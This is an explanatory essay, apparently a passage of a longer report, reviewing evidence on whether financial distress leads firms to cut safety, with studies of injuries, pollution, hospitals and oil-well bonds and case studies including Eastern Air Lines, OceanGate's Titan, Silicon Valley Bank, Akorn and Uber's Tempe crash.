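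New Century's shareholders had little reason to care about loan losses that would arrive only if the company had already failed. A drug company with one year of cash may also have little financial reason to pay for a five-year study of side effects, because by the time the results arrive it will probably have either closed or found enough money to deal with them. Researchers could test this by comparing how long companies with different amounts of cash plan to follow their patients after treatment.

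## Natural experiments on money and safety

Bad management may cause both losses and accidents, and comparing each firm with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines, can't fully rule this out. A better test would be to take two identical companies, give a large sum of money to one chosen at random, and then count the injuries at both. Economists can't do this, so they use outside events that approximate it, such as a change in tax law that benefits only some firms.

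Researchers then compare how the two groups of firms change. If injuries fall by 10% at factories whose owners received a windfall, and by 6% at similar factories whose owners did not, the windfall may explain the difference of four percentage points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a new safety rule. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the windfall, which nobody can check directly.

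### Cash and injuries at work

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied the injury records of 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. On average, about 4% of the workers were injured each year. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. The link may therefore have reflected lasting differences between firms, such as the quality of their managers.

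The link with debt remained. When a firm's debts rose by 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. But this link could be misleading too, because a firm may borrow to buy heavy machinery that is itself dangerous.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore turned to three events that changed how much cash companies had. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a one-time tax rate of 5.25%, rather than the usual 35%. In late 2007, credit markets froze, and companies with debts coming due had trouble refinancing them. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s. These swings changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses, so the researchers looked only at those companies' workplaces that did not produce oil.

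The table shows what their estimates imply. The last column scales each result to a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a firm's assets (one standard deviation). That is much larger than the changes they estimated for the tax cut and the credit freeze.

| Event | Workplaces compared | Change in injury rate | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits | Owners with and without foreign profits | About −2% | −8.7% |
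| Credit freeze | Owners with more and less debt due within a year | About +3% | +11.9% |
| Changes in the oil price | Owners in and out of the oil business | About −2% if the price doubled | −8.4% |

A factory with 1,000 workers would normally have about 41 injuries a year. The credit freeze would have added about one, and a cash shortage of the scaled size would have added about five. The tax cut and the oil price had stronger effects in firms with more debt.

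Each test has weaknesses. Injury rates in the two groups were already changing differently before the credit freeze. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 oil firms. When the researchers compared only workplaces in the same industry, the effect of the tax cut was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. But bad management could explain all of the results only if it coincided with three largely unrelated events, which seems unlikely.

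Cohn and Wardlaw also estimated that each injury costs a firm about $99,000, though the figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, a $500,000 machine guard that prevents two injuries a year pays for itself in about two and a half years. A firm that has to repay a loan in six months may still put off buying the guard. This differs from the judgment-proof problem, because the firm would gain from the guard if it could wait.

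#### When more money makes work more dangerous

Workplaces can also become less safe when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices rose. When prices are higher, a mine loses more revenue by stopping production to repair a tunnel. But injuries fell when mines received more cash without their production becoming more valuable. Researchers who treat every rise in revenue as relief from financial pressure could therefore wrongly conclude that having more money makes firms less safe.

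Lenders may also make workplaces less safe. When a firm breaks the conditions of a loan, called covenants, its creditors often gain more control. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after firms broke their covenants, and attributes this to creditors' pressure to cut costs. Creditors may therefore stop a firm from taking risks with their money but also make its workplaces more dangerous.

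Cohn and Wardlaw describe a conflicting earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. They note that its sample was small and that it did not compare each firm with itself over time. A firm can also cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule.

### Recalls and toxic releases

A shortage of money seems to affect customers as well as workers. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) covers product recalls, using two events that reduced the cash flow of whole industries. Firms with more debt or a higher likelihood of financial distress were more likely to recall products, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls.

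However, recall counts, like airlines' incident reports, can make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one. If the battery company ships its overheating battery and then can't afford to investigate complaints, it may never issue a recall. Recall counts may therefore understate the danger from firms that are desperate for money.

A firm may have less reason to prevent pollution than other harms, because pollution mostly hurts people who neither work for the firm nor buy from it. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied three events that changed how easily US public companies could obtain money and found that companies released less toxic material when money was easier to obtain. The effect was larger where regulators and other outsiders watched less closely. In a summary of this work, Xu and Kim estimated that the extra pollution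 cost society about $8 billion over the years they studied.

Two other studies found similar results. *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) found that toxic emissions fell at plants whose parent companies benefited more from a change in US monetary policy. These plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution, which helps explain the drop in emissions. *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) found that firms released less toxic material after state laws made borrowing easier.

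### Hospitals after the 2008 crash

People often can't tell whether they are receiving good care, so a hospital short of money could lower its quality without losing many patients. Most US nonprofit hospitals hold large investments and use the income to help fund their work. In one large sample of nonprofit hospitals, investments fell in 2008 from 56% to 47% of the value of the hospitals' buildings and equipment.

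Adelino, Lewellen and McCartney (2022), in *Hospital Financial Health and Clinical Choices*, tested whether such losses pushed hospitals toward more profitable treatments. They studied heart attacks, which doctors can treat with drugs or with more intensive procedures, and births, where a caesarean usually earns the hospital more than a vaginal delivery. Hospitals with larger losses increased their use of intensive heart treatments relative to hospitals with smaller losses. The study found no such effect for births, and hospitals as a whole did not suddenly change their treatments after 2008.

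An earlier version, *Financial Condition and Product Quality* (2016), found no overall link between losses and heart treatments, so the published result may depend on how the researchers analysed the data. It also found no change in five measures of patient safety, such as infections after surgery, and suggested that doctors' independence from hospital managers might protect patients. Hospitals with closer ties to their doctors did increase intensive treatments more after 2008, but the increase was not especially large at those that had suffered large losses.

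*How do Hospitals Respond to Negative Financial Shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2013) found that hospitals with large losses delayed buying health information technology and cut unprofitable services. It found no evidence that hospitals spent less on treating patients.

#### Deaths and the quality of care

Later studies found more serious effects. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, examined 34.2 million patient discharges from 542 California hospitals between 2004 and 2014. They compared hospitals that had more than 20% of their long-term debt due in 2008 with similar hospitals that had less due. The death rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points more in the first group, or about one extra death for every 1,000 patients. This difference was about 4% of the average death rate.

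The increase came mainly from for-profit hospitals, which held less cash than nonprofits and cut spending on medical staff and equipment by more. The difference remained when the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis and procedure. This may explain why Adelino and colleagues found so little, since a hospital can choose the same treatment but carry it out less well.

*Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) studied hospitals whose banks underwent stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a crisis. After a test, banks lent these hospitals less money and charged more for it. The hospitals responded by admitting more patients, which raised patient revenue by 5.7%, without adding doctors to match. More patients had to return within 30 days, and the researchers estimated that pneumonia killed 859 more patients a year across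 the affected hospitals. The hospitals became more profitable as their care got worse, so a study that measured financial trouble by profits alone could have missed its link to worse care.

### What managers knew, and how close they were to failure

Most of these studies measure a change in a firm's finances and a later change in harm, but not the decisions in between. Spending is the most likely link, although Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety. The clearest signs of this link are the hospitals' cuts in staff and equipment and the efforts of Goetz's plants to reduce pollution.

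The injury records can't show whether managers judged the danger differently or knowingly accepted more of it. Xu and Kim's finding that weak enforcement makes the effect larger suggests that some firms consider what they can get away with. But inspectors might also correct honest mistakes, so the finding doesn't rule out misjudgment.

Financial pressure could also impair judgment even when no one wants a particular answer. Aghamolla and colleagues found that affected hospitals were slower to provide critical treatment and that each doctor cared for more patients. A doctor with less time for each patient may miss warning signs she would otherwise have noticed.

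Few of the firms in these studies were about to fail. A multinational that brought home foreign profits in 2004 may already have had plenty of cash, and a hospital that lost part of its investments could still be solvent for decades. Kini and colleagues came closer to studying threats to survival by measuring the likelihood of financial distress, but even a firm with a high likelihood of distress may survive for years.

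The effect might be larger in a firm with four months of cash, or it might reverse. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that an "existential threat" could force a firm to run more efficiently, which could reduce injuries. Most distressed banks also reduced their risks. The studies of injuries, pollution and hospitals are good evidence that tighter budgets can cause harm, but they don't show how that harm changes as a firm approaches failure.

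### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that changed who would pay for environmental damage. Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug wells they no longer use, because an open well can leak into drinking water, but a producer that goes bankrupt can leave this job to the public. The law required all producers to post a bond or a similar guarantee that there would be money for the work.

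Suppose a small producer could plug its wells for $80,000 but will have only $20,000 left when the oil runs out. It will probably abandon the wells, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to that $20,000. If it had deposited a $100,000 bond with the state before drilling, it would get that money back by plugging the wells, so spending the $80,000 would be worthwhile.

A producer can instead pay an insurer to guarantee the money. If the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay $100,000, a fair premium is $1,000 a year. At 15%, it is $15,000. The producer then pays for the risk while it still has money. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers in Texas based premiums on each driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

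Such premiums could easily drive a small producer out of business. Boomhower's online appendix shows that the smallest fifth of Texas producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas.

#### Which producers left

The law took effect gradually over a year. Producers renewed their licences annually in a month set by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, and they needed a bond from their first renewal after February 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had bonds with producers that did not yet need them. Among the smallest 80% of producers, output fell by about 5% once they needed a bond. He found no measurable drop at renewal in the three years before or the three years after.

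The next table gives the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left the industry each year. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

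The smaller producers left in large numbers in 2002, while the largest hardly reacted. Many of the small producers' oil and gas leases changed hands, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

#### Fewer abandoned wells

Producers that closed left behind about 16 orphan wells (unplugged wells with no active owner) a month before the law took effect and about three a month afterwards. The number of orphan wells per lease also fell, from about 0.08 to 0.025, so the improvement did not come only from a change in how many producers were closing. Boomhower estimated that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average, mostly through the risk to groundwater, but warned that this figure depends on strong assumptions. If it is right, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year.

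Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third among the smaller 80% of producers, after allowing for how many leases each one ran. Large producers showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower estimated a fall of 51% when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. He couldn't reliably match every blowout to a company, so it is unclear how much of this fall came from small producers.

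Boomhower dated the falls in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any producer had to comply. Producers may have started to improve their records in the hope of lower premiums, but something else could also have changed that summer. He checked the other rules that the Railroad Commission introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The comparison with Louisiana also makes a national change an unlikely cause.

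These results differ from those on injuries and toxic releases. A bond takes money away from a small producer, so if a shortage of cash were the only cause of harm, the law should have increased the harm. The improvement suggests that who will pay for the damage also matters. But some of the improvement came from producers with the worst records leaving, so it doesn't show how much more careful the remaining ones became.

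The producers in Boomhower's study that walked away from unplugged wells knew the wells were unplugged, though they may have honestly thought the wells wouldn't leak. A bond could help whether or not an owner recognizes the danger. It makes the owner pay for the danger, and the premium gives the owner an estimate of it from an insurer that would lose money by being too optimistic.

#### How large a bond should be

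A bond works only to the extent that it covers the cost of the damage. In July 2026, the minimum bond for oil and gas wells on US federal land was $150,000 for one lease, or $500,000 for all of a producer's wells in one state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). Boomhower estimated that plugging and cleaning up a well cost Texas about $14,300 in 2012 dollars. At that cost, $500,000 would pay for about 35 wells, so a producer with 1,000 wells in one state would leave more than 96% of the cost uncovered unless regulators had asked for a larger bond.

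Texas sets its bonds by the number of wells a company has, but the bonds have not always been enough. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year of the pandemic, leading to a wave of abandoned wells. In *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania*, Weber (2021) recommended that Pennsylvania base its bonds on the cost of plugging wells and update them every two years. He also wanted the state to stop capping bonds and to stop letting one bond cover many wells, because each extra well adds to the cost a bankrupt producer could leave behind.

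## Investigations of accidents and failures at firms short of money

Accident investigators can read a firm's emails and question its staff under oath, so they often learn what people knew when they made a dangerous decision. Studies of injury rates or toxic releases can rarely show this. Court records can be just as useful, though a prosecutor's charge is weaker evidence than a guilty plea or a judge's findings after a trial.

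### Faked repairs at Eastern Air Lines

Eastern Air Lines, once one of the largest US airlines, filed for bankruptcy in March 1989 with $2.5 billion of debt, according to Airways' *Eastern Airlines Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*. The FAA had worried about its maintenance for years. In an earlier case, the agency sought a $9.5 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Agrees to Pay Record Fine*. The FAA accused Eastern of putting off maintenance, skipping inspections and repairs the agency had ordered, and still using a landing gear part the agency had condemned in 1968.

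In April 1988, the government announced investigations of Eastern and its parent company, Texas Air. The head of the FAA said that Eastern's current passengers were not at risk, but he also expressed concern about the "apparent insensitivity" of some of its officials (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

In July 1990, a federal grand jury in Brooklyn indicted Eastern and nine current and former managers on 60 counts. The Roanoke Times reported that prosecutors accused managers of routinely ignoring repairs between July 1985 and October 1989 and falsifying documents to hide it. The neglected equipment included radar, landing gear, autopilots and fuel systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Eastern Fliers Don't Seem Worried by Indictment*. The Los Angeles Times (1990) noted that no US airline had previously faced criminal charges over safety rules.

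Martin Shugrue, whom the bankruptcy court had appointed to run Eastern, said the airline would admit to fraudulent maintenance and record-keeping but not to conspiracy. He called the violations "ancient history", and the head of the FAA said the airline now met the agency's standards, according to another Roanoke Times report. But investigators alleged in an affidavit that supervisors kept faking records until November 1990. If they were right, the FAA had repeatedly reassured passengers about an airline whose records it could not trust.

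The supervisors who faked the records knew that the repairs they signed for had not been done, so these were not honest mistakes, like an engineer mistaking a crack for a scratch. The supervisors may still have thought the aircraft was safe if they considered the required work excessive.

Money's role is less clear. Eastern's maintenance budget was $440 million in one year, enough to pay for many repairs. According to the affidavit, the cause was pressure to avoid flight delays, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Delays cost an airline revenue, which Eastern badly needed, but managers at profitable airlines also hate delays. The charges show that Eastern was cheating while it was in financial trouble, but not that it would have cheated less with more money.

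Most of the alleged violations at Eastern Air Lines came before March 1989, when its machinists went on strike and it filed for bankruptcy. This seems to fit Phillips and Sertsios's finding that airlines' service suffers more during financial distress than under bankruptcy protection. However, Eastern flew far fewer flights after the strike, so it also had fewer opportunities to fake repairs.

Eastern eventually agreed to plead guilty to seven charges and pay a $3.5 million fine. By then it was in liquidation, so the government had to wait with other creditors and might never receive any of the money, as Los Angeles Times' *Eastern to Admit It Falsified Repair Data* noted. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, in which a fine does little to deter a company that may not exist when the fine is due. The threat of prison can still deter individual managers, and in February 1991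 the authorities arrested nine of Eastern's former Atlanta officials, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nine Eastern Airlines Officials Arrested* (1991).

### OceanGate and the Titan submersible

OceanGate took customers to the wreck of the Titanic, and at least one paid $250,000. On June 18, 2023, its submersible, the Titan, imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres. All five people on board died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive.

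The Titan had a carbon-fibre hull, which is unusual for a deep-sea submersible that carries people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, explains that normal practice would be to test full-scale models through hundreds or even thousands of dives. OceanGate tested the full-scale hull four times at about the depth of the Titanic. These tests showed that the hull could survive the trip, but not how many trips it could survive.

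#### Warnings before and after the cash shortage

Several people had warned about safety long before OceanGate's worst money troubles. In January 2018, David Lochridge, who ran its marine operations, inspected the company's first hull and criticized it. *OceanGate Titan*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a recorded meeting in which Rush called Lochridge's approach "fundamentally opposite" to his own. The company fired Lochridge soon afterwards.

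In 2019, OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to approve the same hull because of damage and worrying sensor data. He also lost his job, but the company called off that year's Titanic dives and later built a second hull.

There was also a warning about the second hull on July 15, 2022, when people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it was surfacing. Sensors that measured the hull's deformation gave different readings on later dives. The company had these readings but plotted them against time. The pressure on a hull depends on its depth, so dives at different speeds produce different curves even if nothing is wrong. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), plotting the readings against depth would have shown the change clearly.

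The hull had also become noisier. Rush had often said that if a hull went quiet and then started making noises again, that was ample warning of danger. The Coast Guard found that roughly this happened between the 2021 and 2022 expeditions, and that a person with little engineering knowledge could have seen it in the dive log, but OceanGate kept using the hull. The NTSB (2025) also criticized the company's analysis of the sensor data.

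By this time OceanGate was running out of money. Rush advanced the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and it asked employees to go without pay for a while, promising to pay them later. Its last director of engineering wanted to bring the Titan back to Washington State after the 2022 season, remove its inner lining and look for cracks. He testified that he was told the company was low on money and the shipping would cost too much. He left in early 2023, and Rush did not replace him before that summer's dives.

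This testimony links a shortage of money to a missing safety check more clearly than anything else in the cases here. An engineer had identified a specific danger and proposed an inspection to look for it, but he heard that the company could not afford one. An inspection might not have found the damage, but the damage was unlikely to be found without one.

#### Which decisions money explains

Other decisions that the Coast Guard blamed on money are harder to explain that way. OceanGate left the Titan uncovered in a parking lot in Newfoundland from July 2022 to February 2023, through repeated freezing and thawing. The storage company had obtained a quote of CA$1,750 for a protective wrap, but OceanGate never answered its email about the quote. OceanGate's chief executive was lending it more than a million dollars, so it could have afforded the wrap, and neglect seems a better explanation than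 lack of money.

That winter, OceanGate was also trying to avoid much or all of a CA$281,382 sales tax by arranging for a university to import the Titan as scientific equipment. The hull stayed outside while the negotiations dragged on.

The Coast Guard also criticized OceanGate for chartering a cheaper ship in 2023, which had to tow the Titan instead of carrying it on deck. Towing made it almost impossible to inspect or repair the Titan at sea. But in the same report, the Coast Guard also found that the previous ship was unavailable that year, so the choice may have had less to do with money than it suggested in its conclusion.

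It is also uncertain how much harm the storage and towing did. The Coast Guard concluded that the winter outdoors had compromised the hull, but the Canadian investigators couldn't tell whether it had caused any damage. They thought towing alone was unlikely to have contributed, though it might have worsened existing damage.

The two agencies also emphasized different causes. The Coast Guard found that financial pressure had increased the risk in 2023, and that the need to make the Titan look fully operational to investors had affected several decisions. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada put more weight on Rush's power over the company, groupthink and confirmation bias (people's tendency to notice evidence that supports what they already think). It mentioned money mainly in connection with design and testing, where it was easy to measure savings but not the loss of safety.

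The explanations are compatible. Rush was dismissing critics by 2018, so the cash shortage of 2022 can't have started the habit. But in 2019 an engineer with the authority to refuse stopped a damaged hull from going to the Titanic, and in 2023 nobody held his post and the company had less money for another hull. The chief executive was the same and the design was similar, so this rough comparison suggests that the shortage removed some of the last restraints on Rush. However, the damage to the first hull may have been easier to see.

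#### Did Rush believe the hull was safe?

OceanGate's situation in 2023 resembled that of the battery company with a few months of cash. Cancelling the season would have left OceanGate with no dives to sell and nothing to show investors, and a delay might have put it out of business. Some customers were already unhappy about trips that had not taken place.

Rush was piloting the Titan when it imploded. Days earlier, after rough seas had repeatedly slammed the Titan against its launch platform, two worried passengers asked him about the hull, and he told them it was basically "indestructible". He had a commercial reason to say so, but an owner who knowingly puts others at risk usually keeps away from the danger, so his decision to dive again suggests that he at least thought the danger was small.

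Limited liability can't explain why Rush would risk his own life, so a mistaken safety judgment probably played a larger part than a calculated risk. But he had been confident in his design for years, and the investigators did not find that money troubles had made him more confident. The evidence that money troubles reduced inspections is much stronger than the evidence that they changed what he believed.

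### Silicon Valley Bank changes its assumptions

Most of the trouble behind Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 had been building for at least two years. The bank had taken in huge deposits from technology companies while interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank's managers had emphasized growth without adequate controls. Many of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so their owners had good reason to withdraw them quickly.

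Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, it had failed its own tests of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis, and its models had shown that a rise in interest rates could cost it more than its limits allowed. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), found that the bank changed its assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured" and did not fully address the risks. The bank also removed hedges that would have paid out if interest rates rose.

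A new assumption can hide a danger. Suppose a bank has $100 million in bonds that would lose 6% of their value if interest rates rose by one percentage point. It also has $90 million in deposits on which it pays little interest. When rates rise, these deposits become more valuable to the bank, by about 1% for each year that depositors leave their money there. The bank's loss limit is $3 million.

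| Assumed stay of depositors | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $6.0 million | $1.8 million | $4.2 million | No |
| 5 years | $6.0 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

The bonds and the depositors are the same in both rows. In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank made this kind of change by assuming that its depositors would stay longer.

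Changing an assumption after a bad result can be justified. A bank may learn that its customers are more loyal than it thought, and an airline may learn that a part lasts longer than the manual's estimate. But the timing makes the change suspicious. If managers re-examine their assumptions only when a result breaches a limit, they will correct the errors that make their firm look dangerous and leave the ones that make it look safe. Their estimates will become too optimistic even if they believe each correction is right.

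Little in the record suggests that pressure to survive was to blame. The bank made about $1.5 billion in profit in 2022 and became desperate for money only in its last days. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought its managers were focused on short-run profits and on protecting the bank if interest rates fell. The managers were trying to keep earnings up, like the airlines in Madsen's study that were close to their profit goals.

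The bank's supervisors were also slow to see the danger. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that it had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 despite repeatedly finding weaknesses in the bank's risk management. The supervisors' jobs did not depend on the bank meeting profit targets, so the desire for profit can't be the only reason people underestimated the danger.

### Akorn's false drug data

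Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, was not obviously in trouble when its most damaging conduct came to light. In April 2017, the German health-care company Fresenius agreed to buy it for $4.3 billion and take on about $450 million of its debt, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Fresenius Gets Favorable Court Ruling in Ending Merger with Akorn*. Akorn's profits then fell sharply. Fresenius also received two anonymous letters about the reliability of Akorn's test data, investigated, and pulled out a year after signing. Akorn sued to force Fresenius to complete the purchase.

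The Delaware Court of Chancery decided the dispute in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018). According to the law firm Skadden (2018), the court found that Akorn, which made sterile injectable drugs, had serious and pervasive problems with its data and had submitted false data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. Akorn did nothing meaningful about the problems until Fresenius raised them. RAPS, an association for regulatory staff, reported that a consultant testified he would not expect some of the failures even at a maker of Styrofoam cups.

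One executive, Mark Silverberg, sent the FDA a false response about a drug application. BioPharma Dive quotes the judge's conclusion that he wanted to avoid scrutiny until the merger had closed, "when it would be Fresenius's problem".

A sale can affect safety much as an approaching bankruptcy can, because owners have little financial reason to worry about harm that appears after they sell the company. Akorn's shareholders stood to receive $4.3 billion if the sale went through without careful scrutiny.

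The merger can't explain how the problems began, though. RAPS reported Fresenius's allegation that an executive had directed the submission of fraudulent data in 2012, five years before the deal. The court record is good evidence that people at Akorn had a financial reason to hide bad data, but poor evidence that a threat to the company's survival led them to produce it. Delaware's highest court upheld the decision in December 2018.

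Akorn did later run out of money. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020 and shut down in 2023. It then had to recall dozens of drugs, which may still have been fit to use, because it no longer had a quality program to check them. A shortage of money was enough to explain this failure.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Investigators found no such link to money in the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test car on the evening of March 18, 2018, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee at the wheel, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was looking at a phone.

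The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the inattention of the Uber employee testing the car as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.

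IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* reports that Uber cut the number of employees in each car from two to one in October 2017. When there were two, Uber encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the rules. Uber said that it checked at random whether operators were using their phones, but it couldn't give investigators any records of these checks.

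Dropping the second employee presumably saved wages. Although Uber was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, it had billions in cash and investors who were willing to supply more. The NTSB did not list a shortage of money among the causes.

Uber's response to the crash also suggests that money was not the main obstacle. According to Fortune (2019), the company made extensive changes to its self-driving system and told the NTSB that the new software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Before the crash, its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, though Uber could easily have afforded both.

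### Comparing the cases

Only Eastern and OceanGate were clearly short of money when they made the decisions that investigators criticized. The table compares all five cases.

| Case | Short of money at the time? | Main changes | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | Yes | Skipped repairs, faked records | Accepting more risk, possibly as a gamble |
| OceanGate | Yes, by 2022 | Skipped inspection, explained away warnings, removed objectors | Lack of money added to older overconfidence |
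| Silicon Valley Bank | Not until its last days | Removed hedges, changed assumptions | Pursuit of profits |
| Akorn | Not when it agreed to the sale | Hid false data | A gamble that the sale would close first |
| Uber | No | Removed the second operator | Weak safety management |

Cuts in testing and repairs are the easiest mechanism to document. A witness could explain why OceanGate didn't carry out an inspection, and at Eastern there were false signatures for repairs that hadn't been done. But Uber also reduced its checks when it had plenty of money, so a cut in safety spending doesn't by itself show that a firm is in financial distress.

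It is hard to show that a shortage of money changed how people read a warning. OceanGate's staff looked at their sensor data in a way that hid the problem, and Silicon Valley Bank's managers chose an assumption that made its problem look smaller. The bank's managers did this after it had breached a limit, so they probably wanted a better answer. At OceanGate, the cause may have been ignorance. The Coast Guard thought the company lacked the expertise to interpret the data, and a company that can't pay its engineers tends to lose them. A shortage of money can therefore lead to misjudgment even if nobody is looking for a convenient answer.

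Getting rid of objectors affects both how a firm judges risks and what it decides to do about them. After Lochridge's dismissal, OceanGate had one fewer person who might notice a fault, and the remaining staff had reason to fear speaking up. The NTSB described a similar fear at Downeast Airlines, a small carrier whose crash in May 1979 killed 17 people. According to the agency's report, as quoted by Aerossurance, the airline's president bullied staff who disagreed with him, and crews flew "against their better judgment".

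On the night of the Downeast crash, the weather was poor and one engine was reportedly not running properly. The crew knew the engines had just had an expensive overhaul and that cancelling would lose the flight's revenue. The NTSB thought they were reluctant to cancel because they feared criticism. This case distinguishes misjudging a risk from knowingly accepting it better than most, since the crews seem to have recognized dangers they didn't dare act on. It also shows how a company's concern about money can make pilots afraid of their boss, even if the company is not about to fail.

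#### Threat rigidity and gambling

At OceanGate in 2023, fewer people were making decisions, they used little of the available information, and they went ahead with the expedition they had planned. The theory of threat rigidity predicts that an organization will change in these ways when it comes under threat, but Rush already dominated the company in 2018, and its board meetings were largely presentations of his plans. Only the later changes, such as leaving the engineering post empty, fit the theory well.

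The other cases fit it less well. Faking a repair might become a routine, but the reports about Eastern don't show that its managers had stopped taking in information. Silicon Valley Bank's managers were changing their methods rather than keeping them. Uber and Akorn were not facing failure when the relevant conduct began.

Gambling better describes what happened at Akorn, where one executive hoped a problem would stay hidden until someone else was responsible for it. It may also describe Eastern, whose managers could expect punctual flights to bring in money immediately, while any accident or fine would come later, if at all. But nobody has produced a memo in which Eastern's managers weighed those outcomes, and supervisors may only have been obeying orders.

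### Why disasters are a biased sample

People study these cases because they ended badly. If the Titan's hull had lasted another season, OceanGate might have raised new money, retired the submersible and never had to hand over its emails. Its decisions would have been just as dangerous, but few people would have known about them.

Suppose 40 small airlines are short of money, and each has the same 1% chance of a serious accident each year as any other airline. Over ten years, they should have about four accidents. Reports on those four could describe plenty of unpaid bills and postponed repairs, even though the shortage of money had made no difference. If the shortage doubled the risk, there would be about eight accidents, but each report might read the same. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would also need to count the struggling airlines that had no accident.

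Investigators face a similar problem within each case because they start from a failure and search backwards for warnings. A company that does dangerous work will nearly always have some in its files, and investigators rarely examine the ones that managers were right to dismiss. An engineer who predicted the failure becomes an important witness, but investigators may not call one who predicted failures that never happened. Former employees may also remember their doubts as stronger than they were, especially if the company fired them.

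Eastern is a partial exception, because prosecutors charged it over repairs and records rather than a crash. Its case shows that an airline can neglect maintenance for years without a disaster that would bring in accident investigators. But prosecutors also choose their cases, and we don't know whether the airlines they never examined neglected maintenance too.

#### A profitable airline that crashed

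ValuJet, a low-fare airline that started flying in 1993, earned about $68 million in 1995. On May 11, 1996, one of its aircraft caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began among old oxygen generators in the cargo hold. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had packed them without the required safety caps and labelled them as empty.

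The NTSB blamed SabreTech for preparing the cargo badly, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such cargo holds. ValuJet had kept its costs low, grown very quickly, and relied heavily on outside firms for maintenance. It was profitable in 1995, so poor oversight of contractors can develop even in an airline that faces no threat to its survival. If ValuJet had been losing money that year, many people would probably have blamed the crash on its losses.

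#### Bankrupt airlines that did not crash

The large US airlines that went bankrupt after 2001 cut wages, pensions and staff, but during bankruptcy none of them had a fatal passenger crash on a flight it operated itself. United was in bankruptcy from 2002 to 2006, Delta and Northwest from 2005 to 2007, and American from 2011 to 2013. US Airways went through bankruptcy twice between 2002 and 2005.

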